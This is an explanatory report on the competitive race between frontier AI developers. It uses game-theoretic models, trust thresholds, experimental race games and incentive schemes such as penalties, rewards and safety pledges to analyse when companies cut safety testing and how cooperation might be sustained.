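# Easing an AI race through cooperation, trust and transparency between developers

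## Why AI developers race, and what a race does to safety work

An AI race is a competition between developers, the companies that train advanced AI models. Each company gains from being ahead, so it has a reason to give up safety work for speed. The companies with the most capable models are called frontier developers. As of December 2026, the main ones are Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT), Google (Gemini) and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI (Grok). Meta, DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France also train large models.

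Before a developer puts a new model to use, it tests what the model can do, looks for ways it could cause harm and builds safeguards against them. This takes time, and a rival may release something better in the meantime. Developers may respond with rushed deployment, which means putting a model to use before completing the testing and safeguards they had promised, or would have chosen without rivals. "Use" here includes internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company that built it, which often starts long before the public sees the model.

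The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI do not dispute the danger, and in September 2026 they all spoke in favour of a slower pace. But each firm may reason that if it slows down, a rival will press ahead (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*).

### What developers compete for

The most obvious reason to release a strong model first is to win customers, who may then find it a nuisance to switch. The company keeps its advantage for as long as patents or secrecy protect it. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) point out in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that the first company can also get hardware, data and research talent before these run short. These advantages reinforce one another, since revenue pays for the computing power used to build the next model.

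Investors add to the pressure, because a company that hopes to sell shares has an interest in looking like the leader. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) reported in mid-September that Anthropic and OpenAI were both heading for stock market listings that could break records, although OpenAI said it would not go public this year while it continued its safety efforts. In *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026), industry insiders said the race may be impossible to reconcile with the push for safety.

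Developers now also compete for a lead in using AI to build AI. According to InfoQ's Chinese-language article *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026), Anthropic and other developers already use their models to speed up the arithmetic that chips perform and to write code that filters training data. If a better model shortens the work on its successor, a lead of a few months might grow instead of shrinking. Askell and colleagues noted in 2019 that extremely rapid development would probably widen the gaps between companies over time. The prospect of a growing lead makes first place more valuable and gives developers a reason to use a model internally as soon as training ends, when they know least about how it behaves.

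The value of being first is uncertain. Latecomers can learn from the leader's research, watch what customers want and wait until the rules are clearer, and in some industries this has worked better than going first. Askell and colleagues acknowledge this and say their analysis covers the more pessimistic cases, in which the first mover has at least a moderate advantage. They also doubt that the race has an end point. Companies may have to keep competing to stay ahead, in which case the pressure would never end, though it should weaken when one company is far ahead and strengthen when the leaders are close together.

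### How the pressure reaches testing

Safety work costs a developer money and slows it down. The simplest version of the race model in *Modelling and Influencing the AI Bidding War*, by Han, Pereira and Lenaerts, includes both effects. In every round, a team either follows a safety precaution or ignores it, and a team that follows it spends more and falls behind teams that ignore it.

OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019) describes two hypothetical cases. In the first, a company has built a high-performing image recognition model. Its engineers have not adequately checked how the model behaves in the real world, and they know they lack the standards to test everything it can do. But competitors may reach the same niche first, so the company releases the model and gambles that its limited in-house tests are enough. In the second, a company ships drone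 software that meets the regulator's limit on failures. The software includes a safeguard that is meant to explain its decisions, but the company knows the explanations are misleading. Fixing the safeguard would take time, and the regulator lacks the expertise to notice the problem.

When one company cuts safety work to move faster, its expected place in the race improves and its rivals' places get worse, which gives them a reason to cut too. Askell and colleagues argue that this "race to the bottom" eventually leaves the companies in roughly the positions they would have held anyway, but with riskier systems.

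Drug companies also profit from reaching the market early, but Askell and colleagues thought that regulation, lawsuits and customers probably keep them from neglecting safety by penalizing failures. The researchers judged these forces weaker for AI, because buyers and regulators cannot easily tell how safe a complex model is, and much of the harm may fall on people who never bought the product.

Opinions differ on why companies cut corners on safety. The psychologist Joshua Greene told Conn (2017), in *Can AI Remain Safe as Companies Race to Develop It?*, that doing so "is really just an act of selfishness". Musk, whom Conn also quotes, described it as self-defence, since competitors will "crush" a company that does not race. The remedy depends on the motive, because a selfish company needs a penalty, while a frightened one might only need to know that its rivals are being careful too.

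### Two companies, two games

Both accounts describe a collective action problem, in which all the participants would be better off if they all held back, but each has a reason not to. (The public sometimes benefits from such problems, as shoppers do when sellers fight a price war.) The problem has two versions in game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on what others choose.

Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, have each just trained a model and planned eight weeks of tests. Either can keep to the plan or release after two weeks. The table gives the value of each outcome to Alder. Birch faces the same choice with the same numbers.

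| Game | Alder's choice | If Birch tests for eight weeks | If Birch releases after two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Test for eight weeks | 3 | 0 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Release after two | 4 | 2 |
| Stag hunt | Test for eight weeks | 3 | 0 |
| Stag hunt | Release after two | 2 | 2 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each developer does better by rushing, whatever its rival does. If Birch is careful, rushing gets Alder 4 instead of 3, and if Birch rushes, it gets Alder 2 instead of 0. Birch reasons the same way, so both rush and end up with 2 each when they could have had 3. Both rushing is the only equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing its own while the others keep theirs. Trust doesn't remove the incentive to rush, because if Birch promises to test in full and Alder believes it, Alder can still gain by rushing and having the market to itself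 for eight weeks.

The stag hunt changes only the payoff for rushing alone, which falls from 4 to 2. Suppose that rushing alone brings no extra gain, perhaps because an early failure would drive the new customers away. Caution is now the best reply to caution, and rushing is still the best reply to rushing, so there are two equilibria. The name comes from Rousseau's story of hunters who can bring down a deer only if all of them stay at their posts, while any one of them can run off and catch a hare. *The Stag Hunt* (Skyrms, 2001) stresses that the rational choice in this game depends on what a player believes about the other. If Alder thinks Birch will be careful with probability p, full testing is worth 3p to Alder and rushing is worth 2, so Alder should test only if p is above two thirds. At even odds Alder rushes, even though both companies would prefer that both test fully.

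Evidence that raises p from a half to three quarters would therefore change what Alder does. In the prisoner's dilemma, no value of p is high enough to change Alder's choice, because the payoff from rushing is always higher by 2 − p, which is at least 1. Alder would choose differently only if the payoffs changed or the companies were going to meet again.

Repeated interaction can make cooperation worthwhile, but it doesn't guarantee it. Skyrms considers a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 2 if both betray, while a lone betrayer gets 4 and its victim gets 1. After every round there is a 60 percent chance of another. A player who cooperates until the other betrays it, and always betrays after that, can expect a total of 7.5 against a partner with the same strategy. A player who betrays that partner from the start can expect only 7. Two players who always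 betray can expect 5 each, and a cooperator who meets one can expect 4. These totals make the game a stag hunt, in which each player does best to cooperate if it trusts the other to do the same, and to betray if it expects betrayal. Repetition therefore turns the problem into one of trust but doesn't solve it. Developers meet again with every release, but that gives them less reason to cooperate if they come to think that one release could decide everything. Askell and colleagues warn that very rapid progress would make AI development more like a game played once.

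*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) starts from the payoffs in the upper half of the table, which it uses to represent the case for racing towards AI that matches the best humans at everything. It then lowers the value of a mutual race from 2 to 1, because of the catastrophes it could bring, and the value of racing alone from 4 to 3, because the winner may not gain a decisive lead. With these changes, racing is no longer the better choice against a rival that holds back, but it still is against one that races. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) likewise treats a race to superintelligence as a "trust dilemma", another name for the stag hunt. Both works are mainly about states, and their conclusion does not automatically apply to companies, because a company can profit from a release whose risks fall mostly on other people.

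Fudenberg and Koh model two profit-seeking firms. Whether the firms race depends on how likely racing is to cause a disaster that ends both firms' profits. When that risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium of the kind they mainly study. When it is moderate, pacing is also an equilibrium. Pacing means slowing the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up, without halting development. When the risk is high, pacing is the only equilibrium. Roughly speaking, trust matters most when the risk is moderate.

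### Race avoidance since 2017

These worries predate the products now at issue. The 23 principles in the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) came out of a conference that year at Asilomar in California, and more than a thousand AI and robotics researchers signed them. The fourth is that there should be a culture of cooperation, trust and transparency, and the fifth, titled "Race Avoidance", is that teams should "actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards". Neither includes a means of enforcement, and Susan Craw, an AI professor who spoke to Conn that summer, expected the fifth to be quite difficult to police.

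That May, six people had met in Prague for a workshop of the AI Roadmap Institute, which the AI company GoodAI had founded. They discussed how to keep research on general AI from becoming a race in which developers neglect safety to deploy faster. *Avoiding the Precipice* (Afanasjeva, Feyereisl et al., 2017) proposed building trust in small steps, starting where little money is at stake, for example with joint training of talent. It also suggested an anonymous "AI safety helpline" that any developer could consult without revealing what it was working on. GoodAI planned prizes for strategies against rushed deployment under market pressure. Its *Roadmapping the AI race to help ensure safe development of AGI* (2018) then presented three scenarios.

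The Prague group assumed that the first general AI system would more or less decide the race. In 2019, Askell and colleagues, all at OpenAI, dropped that assumption and focused on incentives. They define a company as cooperating if it keeps its safety work at an acceptable level, even if it competes on everything else. They named five factors that make such cooperation more likely, including trust.

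### The levers, and four signs of rushing

Proposals for easing a race use five main methods. Incentives reward careful developers or penalize careless ones. Disclosure lets rivals and the public see a developer's plans, capabilities and safety work. Outside checks let someone other than the developer establish whether its claims are true. Common bodies let companies agree on tests and share news of accidents. Joint slowing is an agreement to hold back together. The review *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) mentions several concrete forms, including shared safety benchmarks, joint attempts to make models misbehave, and a "Windfall Clause" for sharing extraordinary profits. Incentives can work even in a prisoner's dilemma because they change the payoffs. Disclosure and outside checks mostly raise confidence in the rival, so on their own they work only in something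 like a stag hunt.

It is hard to measure whether any of this reduces rushed deployment, because nobody can observe what a developer would have done without rivals. But outsiders can look for traces of four things.

Testing time is the number of days testers had with a model before its release. It is best compared with the testing time for the same developer's earlier models. A shorter period might only mean that the tests now run faster, but it is harder to justify when the new model is much more capable than the previous one.

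A system card is a developer's report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards, published with the model. If the card is missing on release day, either the work was unfinished or the developer did not think it had to show that work. A card published on time can still lack detail.

Comparing a developer's conduct with the safeguards it promised is a stricter check, because the developer set the standard itself. The promise may be a single commitment, which is a public statement about future conduct and is legally binding only where the text says so. Or it may be part of a safety framework, the developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. This check makes companies that promise little look better than they are, and it can miss those that rewrite the policy shortly before a release.

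Delay for safety is the most expensive of the four to fake. Askell and colleagues count willingness to postpone a release as part of responsible development, but a company may describe a product that was late for other reasons as a cautious one. What the company postpones also matters. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic postponed the training of its latest model by at least six weeks, which is different from holding back a finished model that the company may already be using internally.

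## When slowing down pays a developer that expects its rival to do the same

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to reach. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, take these remarks to mean that each firm would like to slow down, but only if its rivals do the same. We can calculate how sure of its rivals a company has to be from what it stands to gain or lose in each case.

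### The trust threshold

Take Alder and Birch again, the two companies deciding whether to finish their tests. Alder's choice depends on four payoffs:

- a, if both companies are careful
- b, if Alder rushes while Birch is careful
- c, if Alder is careful while Birch rushes
- d, if both rush

If Alder thinks Birch will be careful with probability p, caution is worth pa + (1 − p)c to Alder and rushing is worth pb + (1 − p)d. Caution is the better choice when p(a − b) is larger than (1 − p)(d − c), which happens when p is above the threshold

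p* = (d − c) / ((a − b) + (d − c))

The underlying inequality comes from Askell and colleagues, who use b and c the other way round. Here a − b is what Alder gains by matching a careful rival instead of taking advantage of it, and d − c is what Alder loses by staying careful while Birch rushes. In the stag hunt these were 1 and 2, so the threshold was two thirds.

The formula only works if both differences are positive. If b is larger than a and d is larger than c, Alder does better by rushing whatever Birch does, so no amount of trust is enough. This is a prisoner's dilemma if both companies would still prefer mutual caution to a mutual rush. If a is larger than b and c is larger than d, Alder does better by being careful, even when it is certain that Birch will rush. If b is larger than a and c is larger than d, perhaps because two rushing companies would ruin each other but one rushing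 alone would not be ruined, trust makes caution less attractive, since the more Alder expects Birch to hold back, the more it gains by rushing.

The five factors that Askell and colleagues name correspond to the five quantities in the inequality. High trust means a high p, and the other four factors lower the threshold that p has to reach. Shared upside means a is high, because both companies gain a lot from mutual caution. Low exposure means c is not too bad, so a company can tolerate being the only careful one. Low advantage means b is modest, so a company gains little by rushing past a careful rival. Shared downside means d is low, which helps cooperation because a company that expects a mutual rush to be ruinous has less to lose by being careful.

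A single change often affects several payoffs. Customers who pay more for safe products raise a and c. Customers who pay less for unsafe products lower b and d, as do fines and lawsuits. A close race raises b, because a small burst of speed may be enough to take the lead. Hostility between companies lowers c, because it makes losing to the rival more painful. Changing a developer's beliefs can also change the payoffs it expects. If Alder wrongly thinks that a mutual rush would be harmless, correcting the mistake lowers d in its calculation, just as a new fine would.

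Trust also depends on the payoffs. If Birch's incentives to be careful improve and Alder can see that, Alder has a reason to raise p, and Birch can then expect more caution from Alder. Askell and colleagues point out that this feedback can also work in reverse, so one visible breach can set off a spiral of distrust. They therefore see some value in forgiveness, since an apparent breach may be an error or a misunderstanding.

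When companies interact repeatedly, p needs a more specific meaning. Alder has to think it likely that Birch will match its choice, being careful if Alder is careful and rushing if Alder rushes. If Birch would be careful no matter what, Alder would benefit but have no reason to hold back.

### A race game with numbers

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) designed a small game for human players that lets us put numbers on these payoffs. Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026) gave the same rules to language models in *Humans Are More Diverse*.

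Two players each run a company. In every round, they choose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moves a company forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. The players also earn points each round, 1 each if both choose Safe and 2 each if both choose Unsafe. If their choices differ, the Unsafe player gets 2.4 points and the Safe player gets 0.6. These figures come from splitting 4 points in proportion to speed, then subtracting 1 point from each Safe player's share for its precautions.

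The race lasts at least five rounds. After the fifth round and each later one, it has a 20 percent chance of ending, so it lasts nine rounds on average and nobody knows which will be the last. The company that is further ahead at the end wins 100 points, and companies that tie split the prize. But a company that wins or ties may then suffer a setback that wipes out all its points. The chance of a setback is the share of rounds in which the company chose Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk that the experimenters set at 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9. The loser never faces a setback, however often it chose Unsafe.

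Suppose for now that each company plays either Safe or Unsafe for the whole race. Two Safe companies tie and can expect 50 + 9 × 1 = 59 points each, with no risk. A Safe company that races an Unsafe one loses and keeps 9 × 0.6 = 5.4 points. The Unsafe winner would have 100 + 9 × 2.4 = 121.6, and two Unsafe companies would have 50 + 9 × 2 = 68 each, but Unsafe companies keep their points only if they escape a setback. At a maximum risk of 0.6, they escape 40 percent of the time, so their expected payoffs fall to 48.6 and 27.2. The table adds two intermediate risk levels to the three in the experiment.

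| Maximum risk | Both Safe (a) | Unsafe against Safe (b) | Safe against Unsafe (c) | Both Unsafe (d) | Trust needed (p*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 59 | 109.4 | 5.4 | 61.2 | No amount is enough |
| 0.3 | 59 | 85.1 | 5.4 | 47.6 | No amount is enough |
| 0.6 | 59 | 48.6 | 5.4 | 27.2 | 0.68 |
| 0.7 | 59 | 36.5 | 5.4 | 20.4 | 0.40 |
| 0.9 | 59 | 12.2 | 5.4 | 6.8 | 0.03 |

At a risk of 0.1, a company does better by rushing, whatever its rival does. The companies are also slightly better off if both rush than if both are careful, so they don't have a collective action problem. Fernández Domingos and Han calculate that once the maximum risk passes about 0.13, the companies do better if both are careful. Between 0.13 and about 0.51, they are in a prisoner's dilemma. From about 0.51 to 0.92, both rushing and both being careful are equilibria, and which one the companies reach depends on trust.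 Above 0.92, a company does better by always playing Safe, even against a rival that always rushes.

Where trust matters, the confidence a company needs in its rival before it should be careful falls steeply as the maximum risk rises. A company that thinks its rival is as likely to be careful as not should rush at a maximum risk of 0.6 but be careful at 0.7. In that range, convincing evidence about the danger could influence the company's choice as much as evidence about the rival.

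The formula also shows that the best payoff to change depends on how much trust companies need. When they need a lot, it helps more to reduce the reward for rushing. At a risk of 0.6, for example, taking 5 points from a company that rushes past a careful rival lowers the trust threshold from 0.68 to 0.59, while giving 5 points to a careful company that loses to a rusher lowers it only to 0.62. When the threshold is well below one half, compensating the careful loser lowers it more.

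All of this assumes that a company commits to one policy for the whole race. If it can switch, it does better against a rival that always plays Safe by playing Unsafe in the first round and Safe afterward. This keeps it half a step ahead for the rest of the race, and it collects the whole prize at very little risk. In a race of exactly nine rounds with a maximum risk of 0.9, its chance of a setback is 10 percent, and it can expect about 99 points instead of 59.

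Fernández Domingos and Han add two strategies that copy the rival's previous move, one opening with Safe and the other with Unsafe. With these added, always playing Safe is not an equilibrium at any of their three risk levels (0.1, 0.6 and 0.9). At 0.1 and 0.6, the only equilibrium strategies open with Unsafe, and two companies that use them play Unsafe throughout. At 0.9, the only equilibrium is for both companies to open with Safe and copy each other, so both play Safe throughout.

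The reason is a quirk of the rules. A company that opens with Safe and then copies a rival that always rushes finishes half a step behind, so it never faces a setback. It can expect 0.6 + 8 × 2 = 16.6 points. Rushing from the start would get it much less, 6.8, at a setback risk of 0.9, but much more, 27.2, at a risk of 0.6.

So the threshold of 0.68 is too optimistic. At that level of risk, Alder would have to trust Birch both to be careful in general and to resist taking a small lead early on. The game exaggerates this temptation by giving the whole prize to whoever is ahead, even by half a step. Real customers are unlikely to abandon a product because its rival is slightly better. But the example suggests that a promise to be careful "on the whole" is weak protection in a close race.

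### When a disaster would hit both firms

In the race game, a setback hurts only the company that took the risk. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (September 2026), Fudenberg and Koh study a danger that both firms share. Each of two firms chooses a speed from 0 (a complete pause) to 1 (racing) and can change it at any time. A firm's capability is the sum of its past progress. A safety threshold, the level of capability that safety research and institutions can cope with, rises at a fixed rate g that is slower than racing. No disaster can happen while the leading firm is at or below the threshold. Once it is above, there is a constant possibility of a disaster that ends both firms' profits forever.

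A firm's profits grow with its own capability at rate α and shrink with its rival's at rate β, with α > β. If both firms race, each firm's profits therefore grow at rate α − β. If both pace, meaning they keep level with the threshold, profits grow only at g(α − β). The firms discount future profits at rate r, which must exceed α − β for total discounted profits to stay finite.

In the simplest version, the hazard (the chance of disaster per unit of time) jumps to a constant h as soon as a firm passes the threshold. For two firms that start level at the threshold, the value of each path per unit of current profit is then

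pacing: 1 / (r − g(α − β))

racing: 1 / (r + h − (α − β))

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when h is at least (1 − g)(α − β), the growth that each firm gives up when both slow down.

Suppose α − β is 0.10, g is 0.5 and r is 0.15, all per year. Pacing is then worth 10 times current yearly profit. Racing is worth 14.3 times current yearly profit if the hazard is 0.02 (roughly a 2 percent chance of disaster each year) and 7.7 times if it is 0.08. The two values are equal at a hazard of 0.05.

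These figures compare a future in which both firms pace with one in which both race. A single firm cannot choose between those futures, so the comparison alone does not determine what it will do. Fudenberg and Koh therefore look for equilibria in strategies that depend only on the firms' capabilities and the safety threshold. They find that pacing is an equilibrium if the hazard is at least (1 − g)(α − β), and that racing is an equilibrium if the hazard is at most (1 − g)α.

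The lower cutoff is the same as in the joint comparison because either firm can secure at least the value of mutual racing by racing alone. One racing firm advances the frontier as fast as two do, so it creates the same danger, and its profits are at least as high as they would be if its rival kept up. If mutual racing is worth more to a firm than pacing, pacing is unattractive whatever its rival does.

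The upper cutoff concerns a leading firm whose rival never slows down. If the leader slows down at the threshold, it avoids the hazard for a while but gives up profit growth of (1 − g)α. If the hazard is larger than the lost growth, the leader gains by slowing down even though its rival does not, and permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium.

Calculating the upper cutoff requires a value for α itself. If α is 0.20 and β is 0.10, the cutoff is 0.10.

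| Hazard per year | Value if both pace | Value if both race | What can be an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 10 | 14.3 | Racing only |
| 0.08 | 10 | 7.7 | Racing or pacing |
| 0.12 | 10 | 5.9 | Pacing only |

The gap between the cutoffs is (1 − g)β, so trust matters over a wider range of hazards when a rival's progress does more damage to a firm's own profits, as it would for companies that sell near-identical products to the same customers. Inside the gap, both firms prefer pacing, but each is right to race if it expects the other to. The loss from guessing wrong can be small. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's numerical examples, a leader that slows down until a rival that never slows catches up, and only then races, gets about 1.5 percent less than if it had raced at once.

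### What moves the boundaries

When the hazard is constant, faster safety progress lowers both cutoffs because firms that keep level with the threshold give up less growth. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8 in the example, the cutoffs fall from 0.05 and 0.10 to 0.02 and 0.04. A hazard of 0.08, which used to allow either outcome, now rules out permanent racing. This supports shared safety research without relying on anyone's goodwill.

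A higher hazard also favours pacing. So does patience, but only if the danger grows as firms get further ahead of the threshold, because patient firms give more weight to later risks. Racing remains an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can, if the hazard is low enough and rises steadily from zero beyond the threshold.

Whether a pause is worthwhile also depends on how far safety lags when it begins. In this model, existing systems above the threshold stay dangerous during a pause, so firms that stop still face the risk until safety catches up. With a hazard of 0.08 in the example, two evenly matched firms do better by waiting than by racing only if safety would catch up in less than about 2.3 years. At a hazard of 0.12, that limit rises to about 3.9 years. Firms that agree on the danger can therefore leave it too late to slow down, at least if they care only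 about profit.

When firms remember what happened earlier, the threat of racing can sustain pacing. Both firms pace until one of them stops, and then both race forever. As long as the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff, this works exactly when pacing is worth at least as much to each firm as racing. Threats can't sustain pacing when the hazard is below the lower cutoff. Fudenberg and Koh also find conditions under which both firms can do better than pacing by cooperating in another way, taking turns to develop beyond the threshold, but this exposes everyone to more risk.

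All these results assume that each firm sees the other's progress immediately. Pacing is harder to sustain if firms can hide what they have built.

### Stopping first takes more trust than stopping together

In *Racing to Ruin*, which they wrote two months earlier, Fudenberg and Koh ask what happens if a firm's rival might be a company that never stops developing the technology. In their model, stopping is permanent, and the danger comes only from development, so it disappears once both firms have stopped. Neither firm knows whether the other is rational, meaning willing to stop when that is in its interest, and each notices the other's stop only after a delay.

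They illustrate this with a technology so dangerous that two racing firms meet disaster after one year on average, if the rates are yearly. Suppose a firm takes two years on average to notice that its rival has stopped. Stopping together is then worth 10 times current profit to each firm, racing forever is worth 1.2 times, and stopping while the rival races forever is worth 0.7 times. A firm that keeps racing until it has confirmed that its rival stopped gets about 5.5 times current profit.

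With these four values, the formula for p* gives a threshold of about 0.09. If the firms have a common date for stopping, each should stop if it sees at least a 9 percent chance that the other is rational. Without a date, the firm that stops first has to hope that its rival notices and follows before disaster strikes, which raises the threshold to 17 percent.

When trust is below 9 percent in this example, the firms race until disaster in every equilibrium. Between 9 and 17 percent, they may stop immediately or race until disaster, depending on what each expects the other to do. Above 17 percent, a firm is willing to stop first, and two rational firms become less likely to race forever as trust rises. These percentages are low only because racing is nearly worthless in the example, just as hardly any trust was needed in the race game when the maximum risk was 0.9. The thresholds would be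 higher if the danger were milder. The difference between stopping first and stopping together is relevant to what Hassabis and Amodei said, because both described a joint pause and neither offered to pause first.

### Testing the assumptions

These models have only two firms, while four companies lead the field in the United States alone. Pham and colleagues extend the race game to as many as five players. Companies that tie share the prize, so mutual caution becomes less valuable as the field grows, while a company that rushes alone still takes all 100 points. A rough estimate from their rules, again using average race lengths, is that a company does better by rushing while all the others are careful unless the maximum risk is above about 0.51 with two companies, 0.69 with three and 0.83 with five. Adding rivals also makes it less likely that all of them will be careful. If a company gives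 each of four rivals an independent 90 percent chance of being careful, it should expect all four to be careful only 66 percent of the time.

Firms can still show restraint when there are more of them, provided they can all see what the others are doing. *Racing to Ruin* includes a point beyond which a firm would rather stop if its rivals have stopped. At that point, the last active firm would stop. The second-last firm knows this, so it stops too, and the same reasoning works back to the first firm, however many there are. But every firm has to see immediately when another stops and be sure that all the others are rational, which is difficult when companies test their models in private.

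Both groups of researchers also let the players know the risk. Participants in the experiment saw their current chance of a setback on the screen. AI developers have no such display, and they may disagree about the danger. If Alder puts the hazard at 0.12 and Birch puts it at 0.02, Alder wants to pace and Birch wants to race, however much they trust each other. Askell and colleagues add that such disagreement destroys trust, because the cautious company can see that the other has less reason to cooperate. Shared measurements of risk might therefore be as useful as shared promises. If the measurements showed that the danger was low, however, firms that care only about profit would race.

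A firm's incentive to slow down also depends on who suffers when things go wrong. A shared disaster gives a firm a selfish reason to want both itself and its rival to slow down, but most accidents are not shared. A chatbot that gives harmful medical advice mainly hurts its users and perhaps its maker, and a competitor may even gain customers. The Fudenberg and Koh results apply to catastrophes large enough to take down the whole industry and have little bearing on everyday corner-cutting. Even in a catastrophe, a company can't lose more than it has. If a firm worth $100 billion risks causing $1 trillion of damage, nine tenths of the potential loss would fall on others, which is why Askell and colleagues expect companies to give too little weight to extreme risks.

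The companies' payoffs in the race game leave out damage to outsiders. At a maximum risk of 0.1, two companies that both rush earn a combined 4.4 points more than if both were cautious, but they also cause 0.2 setbacks on average. If each setback did more than 22 points of damage to the public, the outcome the companies prefer would be worse overall, and more trust between them would not prevent it.

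Fudenberg and Koh note that if firms gave weight to losses in the rest of society, pacing would be easier to sustain and mutual racing would be an equilibrium in fewer cases. Some firms probably do. Askell and colleagues assume that AI companies care only about profit in order to study a bad case, but they don't find this assumption plausible, since the people who run and staff these companies care about the effects of their work. They also warn that treating companies as pure profit-seekers could help make them so.

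Their last reservation is that being "careful" is a matter of degree in real safety work. A company can also neglect that work without meaning to, and a rival may be unable to tell whether the company has kept its side of a bargain. Alder and Birch could each believe they were cooperating and still accuse each other of cheating. A more precise agreement about what counts as a full test would make such quarrels less likely, even if it left every payoff unchanged.

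## Rewards, penalties and shared profits that make caution cheaper

Incentives can work where trust is not enough, because they change the payoffs. But someone has to fund and enforce them, and a penalty that helps in one race can do harm in another.

### When unsafe play spreads

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, built a race model with five main parameters:

- the prize for finishing first, 10,000 points in their main example
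- the length of the race, for instance 100 rounds for a team that always plays Safe
- the speed gain from playing Unsafe, for instance 1.5, which cuts 100 rounds to 67
- the risk that a disaster wipes out everything a team has earned, if it always plays Unsafe
- the chance in each round that others detect unsafe play, which costs the team that round's income

Teams also earn a small income each round (0.6 to 2.4 points, as in the previous section's race game). A team's score is its average points per round, so finishing sooner raises it. Two Safe teams split the prize over 100 rounds, which gives each 50 points per round plus 1 of income. If it escapes disaster, an Unsafe team that beats a Safe one gets the whole prize in two thirds of the time, which gives it 150 points per round plus 2.4 of income. The table shows the expected scores when nobody detects unsafe play.

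| Risk | Both Safe | Unsafe against Safe | Safe against Unsafe | Both Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 51 | 121.9 | 0.6 | 61.6 |
| 0.6 | 51 | 61.0 | 0.6 | 30.8 |
| 0.9 | 51 | 15.2 | 0.6 | 7.7 |

The 100 teams race in pairs. They tend to copy whoever scores higher and occasionally try something at random, rather than calculating an equilibrium. Safe play tends to spread if it scores better than Unsafe play against an even mix of the two, that is, if the trust threshold is below one half.

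When the prize is large, the teams are jointly better off playing Safe if the risk is above 1 − 1/s, where s is the speed gain. But Safe play spreads only if the risk is above 1 − 1/(3s). With a speed gain of 1.5, these boundaries are 0.33 and 0.78. Han and colleagues call the range between them the dilemma zone, because all the teams would do better with caution and yet unsafe play takes over. The zone is a prisoner's dilemma up to a risk of about 0.67. Above that it is a stag hunt in which a team does better by playing Safe only if it is more than 50 percent sure that its rival will too. The zone widens with more than two teams.

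When the risk is below 0.33, forcing teams to be careful makes them worse off. At a risk of 0.2, it cuts their score from 61.6 to 51. But this score, like the payoffs in the earlier race game, leaves out harm to the public, so the result counts against penalizing harmless shortcuts but is weak evidence about shortcuts that endanger other people.

Detection hardly matters in this short race, because a team that rushes past a careful rival risks losing 2.4 points of income in a round, while the prize is worth 150. A fine based on current revenue would fail for the same reason if developers thought they were close to a decisive lead. In a race of a million rounds, the prize is worth only about a hundredth of a point per round, so the chance of detection becomes important. If both the risk and the chance of detection are fairly low in such a long race, careful teams may take over even though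 they would all earn more by playing Unsafe. Han and colleagues suggest encouraging faster innovation in that case. It is unclear which kind of race AI developers are in. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* notes that existing models concentrate on winner-takes-all contests.

### Penalties, rewards and pledges

In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020), Safe teams can slow down a rival that played Unsafe in the previous round, or speed up one that played Safe. Either action also slows the team that takes it. A real company might report a careless competitor to the authorities or refuse to work with it, and might lend staff or knowledge to a careful one.

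Suppose a penalty cuts the Unsafe team's speed from 1.5 to 0.5. If imposing it slows the Safe team only from 1 to 0.7, the Safe team now wins. If it stops the Safe team completely, the Unsafe team still wins but takes three times as long. Even this penalty can help, because a delayed prize is worth less per round. Safe teams that are willing to stop both sides completely can compete successfully with Unsafe teams throughout the dilemma zone. But a penalty that slows the Unsafe team a lot and the Safe team only a little also suppresses unsafe play when the risk is low, where the teams would have done better without the penalty.

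Rewards do not have this side effect, but a team can accept them and give none in return. Such a team always does better than a generous one, so generous teams remain rare, although they help careful teams recover after unsafe play has spread. In the dilemma zone, penalties usually work at least as well as rewards. Rewards do better only when they are large and slow the giver much less than they speed up the receiver. Han and colleagues therefore recommend rewards when nobody knows how dangerous a technology is, and penalties when the danger is clearly high, as with new aircraft.

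A public institution can provide the incentives, so that careful companies don't have to sacrifice their own speed. It could give careful teams access to shared knowledge and tools, and deny it to careless ones. In their earlier research agenda, Han and colleagues cite work on other cooperation problems in which an institution does best to reward cooperators while they are rare and punish the remaining offenders once cooperation is common. They also warn that incentives must be stronger for more serious offences.

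All these schemes need someone to judge the risk. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) describes a scheme that tries to avoid this by punishing only teams that break their word. Before the race, each of two teams can pledge to play Safe, and the pledge takes effect only if both make it. A team that refuses can play Unsafe without penalty. If a team pledges and then plays Unsafe, its partner or an outside institution, such as the European Union, punishes it by slowing it down.

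Teams have a reason to join because the successful signatories play Safe only with other signatories and Unsafe with everyone else. At a risk of 0.6, a team that stays out and plays Unsafe gets 30.8 points against such a signatory, instead of the 61 it would get against a Safe rival. Two teams that keep their pledge get 51 each, minus any points deducted for joining.

In the simulations, most teams refuse to pledge and play Unsafe when the risk is low. In the lower part of the dilemma zone, teams that sign the pledge and punish cheats come to dominate. At higher risks, most teams play Safe without any pledge. Compared with punishing all unsafe play, the pledge scheme makes teams more cautious in much of the dilemma zone and interferes less when the risk is low.

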